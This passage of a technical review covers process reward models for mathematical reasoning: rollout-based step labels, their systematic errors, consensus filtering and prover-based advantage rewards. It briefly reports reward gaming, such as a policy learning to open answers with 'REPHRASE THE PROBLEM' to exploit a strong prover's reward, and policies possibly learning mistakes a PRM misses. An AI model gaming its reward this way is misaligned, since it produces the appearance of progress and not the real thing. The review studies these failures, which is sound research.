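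For reinforcement learning, Math-Shepherd used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, and rewarded the policy after every step. A PRM built on Mistral-7B supplied the rewards for two policies. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. LLaMA2-7B's rose from 66.6% to 73.2% on GSM8K and from 19.2% to 21.6% on MATH. Using an ORM to reward only the whole solution helped less in all four cases.

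After reinforcement learning, the PRM lost its advantage over a majority vote in choosing among the Mistral policy's solutions. Before training, the PRM's choice among 256 solutions was correct on 37.3% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 35.1% for the majority vote. After training, the figures were 41.1% for the PRM and 42.3% for the majority vote. Peiyi Wang and colleagues think the PRM was no longer strong enough for the improved policy. The policy may also have learned to make mistakes that this PRM misses. But the ORM, which was not used in that training run, fell behind the majority vote by almost as much, and this favours Wang and colleagues' explanation.

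### Finding the first error with fewer rollouts

At eight rollouts per step, a ten-step solution takes 80 rollouts to label. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces this number with a method called OmegaPRM. A PRM can learn from labels that stop at the first mistake, as PRM800K's do, so OmegaPRM only needs to find that mistake.

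OmegaPRM takes a solution with a wrong final answer and runs rollouts from its midpoint. If any succeeds, the first half counts as correct and the search moves to the second half. If none does, the mistake is probably in the first half. In one example from Luo and colleagues, a quarter of the rollouts succeed after step 4, half succeed after step 6, and none succeed after step 7, so step 7 is the first error. For an eight-step solution with eight rollouts per check, the search takes 24 rollouts, while checking the first seven steps one by one would take 56. The number of rollouts grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

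The method also keeps its rollouts and can start a new search from any that ends in a wrong answer, since each of these is another solution with a first error to find. The algorithm prioritises wrong rollouts from points where the completer usually succeeds, an idea that Luo and colleagues took from the convincing wrong answers in PRM800K. With the same amount of computation, they obtained 15 million training examples, compared with 200,000 from checking every step separately. They divide solutions into about 16 pieces, for which binary search alone would save roughly a factor of four, so most of this 75-fold gain presumably comes from reusing rollouts. The gain may be smaller in practice because each stage of a tree search has to wait for the one before, which makes the search hard to spread over many processors. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) went back to plain rollouts in *SCAN* for this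 reason.

Luo and colleagues report that a fine-tuned Gemini Pro model rose from 51% to 69.4% on MATH-500. Most of that gain came from voting, since a plain majority vote over 64 solutions scored 67.2%. Weighting the votes with a PRM trained on PRM800K gave 67.6%. They also found that PRMs classified individual steps with 70.1% accuracy when trained on soft labels and 63.3% when trained on hard labels.

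Binary search relies on every rollout check being right. If steps 1 to 4 are correct and each continuation from step 4 has a 25% chance of succeeding, all eight will still fail 10% of the time, and the search will then look for the mistake among those four steps. In the kind of pipeline that *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes, every step after the supposed first error also gets a negative label, so one wrong check can produce several wrong labels. Luo and colleagues reduce the risk by dropping problems that are too hard or too easy for the completer.

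### How the completer's weaknesses enter the labels

Some label errors are systematic. Step 3 of the earlier algebra example, 5x = 2(3x − 7), is correct, but suppose the completer expands the bracket incorrectly 95% of the time and then reaches a wrong answer. With N = 8 and hard labels, the step gets a 0 if all eight continuations fail, which happens with probability 0.95^8, or about 66%.

A wrong step can also get a 1 if a continuation repairs the mistake. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows a solution that looks for the prime factors of 10,101 and treats 481 as prime, although 481 is 13 × 37. If the completer repairs this mistake in 20% of its continuations, the probability that at least one of the eight reaches the right answer is 1 − 0.8^8, or about 83%.

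| Rollouts per step (N) | Correct step before a trap gets a 0 | Wrong but repairable step gets a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 20% |
| 4 | 81% | 59% |
| 8 | 66% | 83% |
| 16 | 44% | 97% |
| 32 | 19% | 99.9% |
| 64 | 4% | almost 100% |

More rollouts make the correct step more likely to be labelled correct, but they also make it nearly certain that the wrong step will be. Peiyi Wang and colleagues saw signs of this on 160 GSM8K steps that they labelled by hand. With LLaMA2-70B as the completer, hard labels were 86% accurate at N = 4 and became less accurate as N grew. They attributed the decline to false positives.

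Soft labels don't drift upwards like this. As N grows, they settle at 0.05 for the correct step and 0.20 for the wrong one. But the wrong step still has the higher label, and no threshold on the number of successes would put the two in the right order. With few rollouts, the labels are also noisy, since repeating the procedure can give a different count, as *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out. At N = 8, the soft label for the wrong step would be 0 about 17% of the time and at least 0.375 about 20% of the time.

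A rollout label therefore estimates the completer's chance of success from a step, not whether the step is valid. If a stronger completer succeeded 70% of the time from either step, both would almost always get a hard label of 1, even though the steps hadn't changed.

The known answer protects against one kind of shared error. When the completer continues from a wrong step without correcting it, it usually reaches a wrong answer, so the step correctly gets a 0. Rollouts therefore label a mistake well when the policy makes it every time and never repairs it. The false positives are mistakes that the completer sometimes repairs and mistakes that don't affect the final answer, such as the boat's 0.2 litres for every ten feet. Repairable mistakes can still do harm. A PRM that had fully learned the hard labels would score the step about 481 at 0.83, even though the completer fails from there four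 times in five.

### What happens when the completer changes

In Math-Shepherd's comparison, larger completers produced labels closer to the human ones. LLaMA2-70B's labels became much worse when Peiyi Wang and colleagues removed the questions behind the 160 test steps from its training set, and they concluded that a completer should learn the questions in advance. Having seen a question presumably helps a model avoid the traps in it. It might also help the model recover from wrong steps, and their overall measure doesn't separate the two effects.

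Xie and colleagues ran a broader comparison on harder problems, using seven Qwen models as completers and comparing the hard labels with the human labels in PRM800K's test set. They then had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model read the successful continuations, and they stopped counting those that explicitly corrected the step as successes. The F1 score below combines precision and recall.

| Completer | Accuracy | F1 | F1 without self-corrected continuations |
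|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 65.5% | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 66.5% | 0.650 | 0.717 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.6% | 0.674 | 0.726 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 66.5% | 0.671 | 0.729 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 61.0% | 0.521 | 0.685 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 61.0% | 0.551 | 0.687 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 63.1% | 0.549 | 0.680 |

Here a bigger completer was no better. The smallest model had the highest F1, and the three general-purpose models did worst, even at 32 billion parameters. Those three also gained the most from the filter, which suggests that much of their disadvantage came from repairing mistakes. Filtering helped the resulting PRM as well. Its average score on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 to 44.3, and its score for the step that treats 481 as prime fell from 0.89 to 0.43. (Zhang and colleagues audited rollout labels on a larger scale, which the next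 section covers.)

Ding and colleagues explain why a larger completer can make the labels either better or worse. They ran four completers on ProcessBench's solutions, where people had already marked the first error. On problems that a completer seldom solved, it tended to place the error too early, because it failed even from correct steps. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct tended to place the error too late on problems it usually solved, because it corrected the mistake and still reached the right answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's late placements were spread more evenly across easy and hard problems.

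Their remedy is to divide a step's success rate by the completer's success rate on the whole problem and cap the result at 1. If the completer solves a problem from the start only 5% of the time, a correct step with a 5% success rate gets a 1. If it solves the problem 80% of the time, a wrong step with a 20% success rate gets 0.25. This corrects for the completer's overall ability, but not for its skill at repairing particular mistakes.

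The dependence on the completer also causes trouble later, when the PRM scores a different policy. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the PRM's error into two parts:

r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

where r is the PRM's score, q₁ is the completer's chance of success from the step, and q₂ is that of the policy now using the PRM. Better training can shrink r − q₁, but q₁ − q₂ remains even if the PRM has learned its labels perfectly. When Qiao and colleagues used a weak 2-billion-parameter policy, the scores were too high on average. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, found the same pattern with six policies and point out that a PRM's input doesn't include which model will continue the solution. This overestimation is not a correlated error in the strict sense, since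 a PRM can be too generous to a weak policy without being especially blind to that policy's mistakes.

### Shared labels and shared backbones

A PRM can share a backbone with the policy without learning from the policy's rollouts. In Math-Shepherd's reinforcement learning, for example, the policy and the PRM were both built on Mistral-7B, but the labels came from LLemma-7B. Conversely, Ding and colleagues trained a PRM built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct partly on 71,000 solutions that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had both written and completed. That PRM could learn the Llama model's label errors even though the two don't share a backbone.

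*MM-PRM* (2025) combines both routes by using one fine-tuned version of InternVL2.5-8B, a model that takes in images and text, to write the solutions, complete them and serve as the PRM's starting point. Using the PRM to choose among 16 solutions still raised that policy's accuracy from 33.9% to 42.8% on the project's own test set. Without a second PRM that had a different completer or backbone, we can't tell how many more mistakes an independent PRM would have caught.

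There is some evidence that training a verifier on labels from a policy's rollouts does only limited harm. Zihan Wang and colleagues found that verifiers trained on one model's rollouts also helped a different, more capable policy, and concluded that the verifiers were not overly biased towards the first model's mistakes. The improvement is consistent with that conclusion, but it doesn't show whether the verifiers accept the first model's mistakes more often.

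Math-Shepherd's reranking results allow a rough check on the backbone route, because two pairs of policies were about equally accurate under majority voting. On GSM8K, the PRM built on LLaMA2-70B cut the error rate of the LLaMA2-70B policy from 12.0% to 6.8%, and that of the unrelated DeepSeek-67B from 11.8% to 6.7%. On MATH-500, the PRM built on LLemma-34B raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points for LLemma-34B and 1.6 for DeepSeek-67B. If sharing a backbone had made the PRM much more likely to accept the policy's mistakes, LLaMA2-70B and LLemma-34B should have gained less than DeepSeek-67B. However, the PRMs had also trained on solutions from smaller Llama models, which could have hidden a weakness in the backbone, as with PRM800K.

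## Qwen2.5-Math-PRM: an audit of rollout labels

Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team first tried to build a PRM with Math-Shepherd's method on a larger scale. They gathered about 500,000 problems with known answers, sampled six to eight solutions to each from Qwen's own mathematics models, and labelled each step using eight rollouts. When the resulting PRM chose among eight solutions, it was right less often than a majority vote. The team then compared PRMs trained on rollout labels, a judging model's labels and human labels, and found that the ranking depended on how it tested them.

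### Testing whether a PRM finds the first error

Best-of-N measures whether a PRM picked a right answer, but not whether it found the mistakes in the solutions it rejected. To test that directly, the team used *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that several team members had helped build. It contains 3,400 solutions, and people with doctoral-level mathematical expertise marked the first wrong step in each, if there was one. The solutions cover 400 problems from GSM8K and 1,000 each from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The last two contain olympiad-level problems. In each of the four sets, half the solutions reach the right answer.

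One problem asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, and answers 28 instead of 152. A PRM gets credit only if the first step it rejects is the one containing that claim.

Three annotators checked each solution, and up to two more joined if the first three disagreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three annotators agreed, so the benchmark probably has too few of the mistakes that are hardest to judge.

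The benchmark's F1 score combines two accuracies. If a is the share of flawed solutions in which the PRM names the right step, and c is the share of sound solutions that it accepts in full, then

F1 = 2ac / (a + c)

This F1 differs from the usual one, which combines precision and recall. A PRM that accepts everything scores 0, because a is 0. On Omni-MATH, a PRM that the Qwen team trained on Math-Shepherd's published labels accepted 95% of the sound solutions but located the error in only 4% of the flawed ones, for an F1 of 7.7. The overall score is the unweighted average of the F1 scores on the four problem sets.

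The false positive rate can't be calculated from these figures, because ProcessBench counts it as a failure when a PRM rejects a solution but flags the wrong step. This seems to matter for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, the model the team eventually released. *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025), a test built around different patterns of reasoning, reports that the model tends to flag errors later than they occur.

### Rollouts, a judging model and people

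Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on four sets of labels. The first two were rollout labels, one from Math-Shepherd's public data and one from the team's own. For the third, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged the solutions in the team's rollout data step by step, stopping at the first error. The fourth was PRM800K without the problems that appear in the tests.

The table gives best-of-8 accuracy, averaged over seven test sets, for three ways of combining the step scores. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generated the solutions, and a majority vote over them scored 66.2%.

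| Source of labels | Training examples | Best-of-8, product | Best-of-8, minimum | Best-of-8, last step | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd's rollouts | 440,000 | 64.3% | 64.9% | 65.4% | 28.9 |
| The team's rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9% | 64.1% | 66.7% | 40.1 |
| Judging model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 65.6% | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 65.6% | 64.7% | 56.5 |

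The second and third rows are the fairest comparison because only the labels differ. The judge's labels raised F1 by 6.4 points. The human labels gave a still higher F1 with less than a third as many examples, although PRM800K covers only MATH problems. Some of that further gain may come from the solutions, since OpenAI chose most of them because they were convincing but wrong.

Increasing the number of rollout-labeled examples from 860,000 to 3 million didn't close the gap, as F1 only rose from 40.1 to 40.2. Random label errors tend to average out as a dataset grows, so this plateau suggests that many of the errors were systematic.

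The team normally counted a step as correct if any of its eight rollouts succeeded. As they raised the number of successes required, F1 fell from 40.2 to 29.5. Requiring more successes should catch more of the mistakes that a completer sometimes repairs, but it also rejects sound steps on problems the completer seldom solves. The second effect seems to have been larger here.

### Why best-of-N and error location disagree

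When Zhang and colleagues multiplied step scores together, as in their main tests, the model trained on their rollout labels ranked first on best-of-8 and third on ProcessBench. They attribute this to the policy's tendency to reach right answers through wrong steps. They checked by hand a random sample of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solutions with right answers, and found a flawed step in 5.1% of them on GSM8K, 11.9% on MATH, 27.4% on OlympiadBench and 43.4% on Omni-MATH.

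Suppose the policy writes eight solutions to an olympiad problem. Three guess the right answer from an unproved pattern in small cases, and the other five reach wrong answers. A PRM that checks every step should score all eight low, so its choice among them is almost arbitrary. A PRM that ignores the missing proof and predicts whether the final answer is correct will pick one of the three, which best-of-8 counts as a success.

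ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, 259 of them from Omni-MATH. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels located the error in 3 of those 259, and the PRM trained on PRM800K located it in 73. This is consistent with rollout labels being unreliable for mistakes that don't affect the final answer.

The 72-billion-parameter PRM that the team later released was much better at locating errors than the team's ORM of the same size, but almost no better at choosing answers. On ProcessBench, where the team had the ORM score each partial solution, the PRM got 78.3 and the ORM 38.9. On best-of-8, the PRM scored 69.3% and the ORM 68.9%.

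Zhang and colleagues also looked at which step received each PRM's lowest score. For four public PRMs, it was the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. They conclude that developers who select PRMs by best-of-N have ended up with models that behave like ORMs. This evidence is weaker, because the two PRMs with the lowest shares, 9.1% and 9.8%, were trained on rollout labels, and one of them located only 3 of the 259 errors.

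The best-of-8 ranking is also fragile. When each response is scored by the product of its step scores, only 1.6 points separate the best set of labels from the worst. When it is scored by the minimum, the judge's labels and the human labels rank above both sets of rollout labels. So part of the disagreement between the two tests comes from using the product instead of the minimum.

The tests can disagree for other reasons too. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) describes a PRM that identifies the type of error before scoring the step. It had a lower ProcessBench F1 than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (69.5 against 73.5) but did better at guiding a search step by step (48.25% against 46.8%). *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends reporting a step-level score alongside final-answer accuracy. The step-level score is more relevant to errors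 the PRM shares with the policy, because a PRM can choose good answers while scoring the policy's usual mistakes as correct.

### Keeping only the labels that agree

Zhang and colleagues used consensus filtering to clean up the rollout labels, keeping a training example only when the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the error was. The filter kept about 350,000 of the 860,000 examples, and F1 rose from 40.1 to 46.3. Training on the judge's labels alone had given 46.5, so at this scale filtering produced about the same F1 with 40% of the data, but no improvement.

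With hard labels, filtering the larger dataset from 3 million examples to 1.5 million raised F1 from 40.2 to 66.5 and best-of-8 accuracy from 65.4% to 67.2%. With soft labels, F1 reached only 49.3, perhaps because many sound steps still had labels below 1. Zhang and colleagues report no PRM trained on the judge's labels alone at this size, so it is unclear how much of the 26-point F1 gain required agreement between the judge's labels and the rollout labels.

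The team used the same filter for the PRMs it released, which scored 73.5 (7 billion parameters) and 78.3 (72 billion). The 7-billion-parameter model located the error in 145 of the 259 Omni-MATH solutions with right answers and wrong steps. It also scored higher than its judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which scored 61.2 when prompted to find the errors itself. That would be unlikely if the PRM had simply copied the judge's mistakes.

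The gains in choosing answers were smaller. The 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 67.6% on best-of-8, compared with 66.2% for a majority vote and 74.7% for always picking a correct solution when there was one. When it chose among 64 solutions on a different set of tests, it scored 56.1%, just below the majority vote's 56.3%.

These ProcessBench scores were the best among open PRMs in early 2025, but OpenAI's o1-mini already scored 87.9. *LeanPRM* (2026) reports 79.5 for a general 8-billion-parameter model before any training on that project's proof-checking data.

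### Correcting for completers that repair mistakes

Consensus filtering discards an example when the two labels conflict, whereas Xie and colleagues try to correct the labels. Their first correction is the filter described in the previous section, which uses a judge to discount continuations that repair the step. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the completer, this filter raised the labels' agreement with human labels from 66.5% to 69.3%.

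The judge can't correct the opposite error, in which a sound step gets a 0 because the completer fails later. Nothing in a failed continuation shows whether the earlier step was wrong. For these cases, Xie and colleagues use the PRM itself. After a first round of training, it scores every training step, and the label y changes according to the rule

if |r − y| > δ, replace y with r

where r is the PRM's score and δ is a threshold. They repeat this three times, with δ at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and retrain the PRM each time. In one example, a solution correctly converts 212 in base 3 to 23. The PRM trained on the original labels scored this step at 0.40, and the final PRM scored it at 0.89.

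Relabelling raised the PRM's ProcessBench F1 further, from 44.3 to 57.4. The project used 128,000 solutions, less than a tenth of the Qwen team's filtered dataset. In best-of-8 selection with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the policy, accuracy rose from 71.5% with the original labels to 74.7% after the judge's corrections and 75.9% after relabelling, about the same as majority voting (75.8%).

The rule replaces the label with the PRM's score whenever the two strongly disagree. Xie and colleagues justify this by saying that little noise remains after the judge's corrections, but 69.3% agreement with human labels still leaves quite a lot of noise. If the rollouts correctly label a wrong step 0 and the PRM scores it 0.9, the rule changes the label to 0.9, and the next round of training reinforces the PRM's error. The rise in F1 shows that relabelling helped on average, but it may still have erased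 correct labels for the mistakes that the PRM's backbone is worst at recognising.

### When every model comes from the Qwen family

In both the Qwen team's project and Xie and colleagues' project, Qwen models wrote the training solutions, completed them, judged them and served as the PRM's backbone. Neither paper tests whether the resulting PRMs accept the mistakes of Qwen policies more readily than those of other policies, so we can only infer how filtering affects shared errors.

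Agreement between related models could mislead. For example, suppose the rollouts and the judge each miss 30% of mistakes, and the filter keeps an example when both catch the mistake or both miss it.

| Mistakes that both miss | Examples kept | Kept examples with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 9% (independent errors) | 58% | 16% |
| 20% | 80% | 25% |
| 30% (identical errors) | 100% | 30% |

Filtering halves the rate of wrong labels if the rollouts and the judge make independent errors, and changes nothing if their errors are identical. The real filter kept only 40% to 50% of the examples, so the two must often have disagreed, at least about where the error was, which means their errors were far from identical. That makes sense, because the rollouts depend on a known answer and the judge only reads the solution.

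The known answer also affects which shared mistakes reach the training data. If no Qwen model recognises a mistake that changes the final answer, the rollouts still give the step a 0 but the judge accepts it, so the filter discards the example. If the mistake leaves the answer unchanged, like the unproven pattern in the olympiad example, the rollouts and the judge both accept the step, and the PRM trains on the wrong label. Such mistakes may be common, since 43.4% of the solutions with correct answers that Zhang and colleagues checked on Omni-MATH contained a flawed step.

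Consensus filtering also discards many of the examples for which a human label would be most useful. The PRM never gets a negative label for a mistake that the judge can't detect, so it has to rely on what its Qwen backbone has already learned. OpenAI's labelling procedure instead sent people the wrong solutions that its PRM scored highest.

The best-of-8 results allow a limited check within the family, because the team tested both of its PRMs on two policies and each PRM shares its exact backbone with one of those policies.

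| PRM | Gain over majority vote, 7B policy | Gain over majority vote, 72B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | +1.4 points | −0.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | +3.1 points | +0.5 points |

Both PRMs helped the larger policy less, even though the smaller PRM shares its exact backbone with the smaller policy. This suggests that sharing a backbone isn't the main problem. The larger policy's mistakes may be harder to spot, and it also had slightly less room for improvement. Since all four models are Qwen models, the comparison can't reveal a weakness that the whole family shares.

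ProcessBench could provide a more direct test. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that evaluation is circular when judges from one family supply both the training signal and the final evaluation. ProcessBench avoids this because people marked its errors. It also records which model wrote each solution. Eight Qwen models wrote 1,480 of the flawed solutions, including 257 by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the smaller PRM's backbone. Four Llama models wrote 741.

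The published scores are averages for each problem set. Splitting them by the model that wrote each solution would show whether the Qwen PRMs miss more of the Qwen models' mistakes, and a PRM with a Llama backbone could show whether those mistakes are simply harder to find. Repeating the filtering with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the judge could test the labels separately, since its ProcessBench score of 58.0 is close to the Qwen judge's 61.2. If the new PRM caught more of the Qwen policies' mistakes but no more of the Llama policies', the Qwen judge had probably let errors it shared with the Qwen policies into the labels.

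## Rewarding Progress: labels from a different policy

A rollout label records how often a completer succeeds after a step. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) argues that a process reward should instead measure progress, meaning how much the step changed that success rate. It also argues that the rollouts should come from a second model, the prover, rather than the policy being trained.

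In Rewarding Progress, the labels come from a prover, a model other than the policy. Setlur and colleagues wanted a prover that helps the policy learn, which requires it to agree at least partly with the policy about which steps are good. Taking labels from another model therefore may not fully remedy shared errors.

### Values and advantages

Let s be the problem together with the steps written so far, and let a be a possible next step. For any policy π:

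- Q^π(s, a) is the probability that π reaches the right answer if it continues after step a.
- V^π(s) is the average of Q^π(s, a) over the next steps that π might write, weighted by how likely it is to write each one.
- A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s) is the advantage of the step, meaning how much it raises or lowers the chance of success.

In the algebra example from the first section, the policy has a 72% chance of success after step 3, 5x = 2(3x − 7). If it expands the bracket correctly, it always succeeds, so the correct expansion has an advantage of 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. If it expands the bracket incorrectly, it recovers 30% of the time, so the wrong expansion has an advantage of 0.3 − 0.72 = −0.42.

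The difference between Q and A matters when a search can keep only a few partial solutions. In an example from Setlur and colleagues, a beam search holds two, with success rates of 0.60 and 0.30. One possible next step raises the first to 0.70, and another lowers it to 0.55. The best next step for the second raises it to 0.50. A search that keeps the two highest values of Q drops the second solution, although its new step made the most progress, and keeps the step that lowered the first solution's success rate.

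The reward they propose combines the two quantities:

Q^π(s, a) + α·A^μ(s, a)

Here π is the policy in training, μ is the prover, and α sets how much the prover's advantage counts.

### Why the policy can't be its own prover

A policy-gradient algorithm moves the policy in the direction ∇log π(a|s), multiplied by the reward for step a. Subtracting V^π(s) from that reward leaves the average update unchanged, because V^π(s) is the same for every possible next step:

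Σ_a π(a|s)·∇log π(a|s)·V^π(s) = V^π(s)·∇Σ_a π(a|s) = V^π(s)·∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all the next steps always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Rewarding A^π therefore gives the same average update as rewarding Q^π. If the prover is the policy itself, the combined reward multiplies the update from outcome reward alone by 1 + α, which a higher learning rate would also do.

This result is about averages, and step-level estimates can still make each update less noisy in a real training run. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) rewarded the steps of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy using its own rollouts. After the same number of updates, the policy was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than with outcome reward. But the rollouts used 91% of all generated tokens. Compared with outcome reward, the policy trained on step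 rewards was 14.3 points less accurate with equal tokens and 7.8 points less accurate with equal training time.

### Provers that are too strong or too weak

Suppose the policy might write either of two steps. A very strong prover succeeds 99% of the time after either one, and a very weak prover succeeds 1% of the time. With either prover, the two steps have equal advantages, so the policy isn't trained to prefer one. A prover that succeeds 70% of the time after the first step and 30% after the second distinguishes them. If that prover would write each step half the time, its success rate before the step, V^μ, is 0.5, and the advantages are +0.2 and −0.2.

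Strong provers fail because they can solve the problem regardless of what the policy has written so far. If the reward uses such a prover's Q instead of its advantage, even a useless step gets nearly the maximum reward. When Setlur and colleagues used the prover's Q as a reward, the policy learned to begin its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and then often got them wrong.

To get provers of different strengths, Rewarding Progress used best-of-K versions of the policy, which sample K solutions and keep a correct one if there is one. If the policy succeeds with probability q after a step, the best-of-K prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. The table applies this formula to two steps, one after which the policy succeeds 10% of the time and one after which it succeeds 2% of the time.

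| K | Success after the better step | Success after the worse step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the policy itself) | 10% | 2% | 8 points |
| 4 | 34% | 8% | 27 points |
| 16 | 81% | 28% | 54 points |
| 32 | 97% | 48% | 49 points |
| 128 | 100% | 92% | 8 points |

The difference peaks at around K = 20 here, and at a lower K when the policy succeeds more often.

The formula also shows that a best-of-K prover's success rate rises whenever the policy's does. The prover therefore ranks the possible next steps in the same order as the policy, though it can enlarge a small difference between two steps.

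### How much the prover has to agree with the policy

Setlur and colleagues call a prover complementary if its advantages differ enough between the policy's possible steps and don't conflict too much with the policy's own advantages. They support this with a lower bound on how much one update improves the policy's average success rate:

improvement ≥ C·γ·( E[Var(A^μ)] + E[A^μ·A^π] )

C is a positive constant, γ is the learning rate, and the averages run over states and the policy's possible next steps. The first term measures how well the prover tells steps apart, and the second measures how closely its advantages agree with the policy's. The bound assumes exact values of Q^π and A^μ, a separate parameter for every step in every state, a small learning rate, and an idealised update called the natural policy gradient.

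The first term appears to be a mistake. At one point the proof uses the new policy minus the old one, where the preceding lines give the old minus the new. Working directly from the same update rule, with α = 1 as in the proof, the improvement for a small γ is proportional to

γ·( E[(A^π)²] + E[A^μ·A^π] )

So in a single update, the prover helps only through its agreement with the policy. Suppose the policy succeeds 1% of the time after either of two steps, while the prover succeeds 70% of the time after one and 30% after the other. The prover clearly separates the steps, but moving the policy towards the first leaves its success rate at 1%. Any benefit can only come later, if the policy learns to finish solutions from that step.

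An experiment in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) fits the corrected formula better than the published one. The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, had to find a path through a graph with ten branches of ten nodes each, and it never succeeded. Prakash and Buvanesh trained two provers that solved the task about 65% and 85% of the time. These gave non-zero advantages to about 50% and 60% of steps, so they distinguished between steps. The policy still solved nothing, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh think the provers were poorly aligned with the policy. Both provers had the same backbone as the policy, so a shared backbone doesn't guarantee alignment.

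A badly chosen prover may slow learning without changing which policy is best. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that maximising the total of any policy's exact advantages leads to the same best policy as maximising outcome reward. This guarantee does not extend to rewarding Q. Over a full solution, the advantages add up to the final reward minus the prover's success rate at the start, because the success rates in between cancel. If a wrong step raises the prover's success rate from 0.3 to 0.7 and the answer turns out wrong, the step gains 0.4 but later steps lose a total of 0.7.

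The method in *Rewarding Progress* credits each step with only its own advantage, so the later loss doesn't cancel the credit for the wrong step. A trained PRM also makes its own errors. The guarantee from Jia and colleagues allows for these, but weakens as the errors grow and as the training data cover fewer of the steps a policy might take.

### Results in search and reinforcement learning

For their policies, Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned the 2B, 9B and 27B Gemma 2 models on MATH. They trained their PRM, which they call a process advantage verifier (PAV), to predict the prover's success rate after each step. Subtracting each prediction from the next gives the advantage. They compared beam search using the combined reward against best-of-N using an ORM. In reinforcement learning, they compared the combined reward against an ORM's reward alone.

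| Policy | Search: gain in accuracy | Search: compute efficiency | Reinforcement learning: gain in accuracy | Reinforcement learning: sample efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 10 points | 5 times | 7 points | 6 times |
| Gemma 9B | 10 points | 2 times | 6 points | 5 times |
| Gemma 27B | 8 points | 1.5 times | not tested | not tested |

One passage of the paper reports a 5 to 10 times gain in compute efficiency for search. The search comparison changes both the search method and the reward, so a fairer test of the reward uses beam search in both cases. Beam search with Q^π alone needed eight times as much compute as beam search with the combined reward.

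The choice of prover mattered. For the 2B policy, best-of-4 worked best among the best-of-K provers with K from 2 to 32. When models of all three sizes served as provers for each other, the 27B policy gained more from the 9B prover than from the 27B one. In reinforcement learning, the 2B prover worked best for both the 2B and 9B policies, although both outperformed it early in training.

That 2B prover was an earlier version of the 2B policy, from before another round of fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning. The two must have been similar at first, so the prover's advantages would initially have pushed the policy in much the same direction as outcome reward. Part of the gain may therefore come from less noisy feedback, not from the prover supplying information the policy lacked.

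Generating the labels also takes a lot of computation. For each policy, Setlur and colleagues collected over 300,000 partial solutions and estimated each one's success rate from 20 rollouts, which comes to about 6 million continuations. The PAV cut the computation for reinforcement learning on the 2B policy from 5.9 × 10^18 to 2.5 × 10^18 operations. At 200 tokens per continuation, generating the labels with a 2B model would take roughly 5 × 10^18 operations, so the PAV probably has to be reused before it saves computation overall.

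### Learning what the base model can't do

After reinforcement learning with a PAV, the 2B policy solved some problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts, and more of them than a policy trained with an ORM did. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) explain theoretically when process rewards can take a policy beyond what its base model already does.

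They consider problems with exactly one correct response, N tokens long, where each token has k possible values. With outcome reward, a policy that has no idea of the response must guess all N tokens at once, which can take on the order of k^N attempts. With a reward that confirms each correct token as it appears, the policy can find them one at a time, in about N·k attempts. It's like opening a combination lock that clicks at each correct digit. For N = 128 and k = 32, the sizes used in one of their experiments, k^N is more than 10^192 and N·k is 4,096. (The full bounds also include factors for the target error and for how clearly the correct tokens stand out.)

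Outcome reward works efficiently on a problem only if the base model has a reasonable chance of writing the whole correct response, whereas process reward requires only a reasonable chance of writing each next token after a correct beginning. In the experiment, the base model's chance of a correct response was below 10^-12 on four of 32 clusters of problems. Training with outcome reward left those chances at practically zero, while training with process reward raised their average.

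The theory covers simple models that train only a final linear layer, and it assumes a process reward that is always right, which gives the policy information it lacks. A best-of-K prover doesn't provide such information, because if the policy never succeeds, the prover never does either, and every advantage is zero. A trained PRM might also accept the wrong token that the policy prefers, and the policy would then continue from that error.

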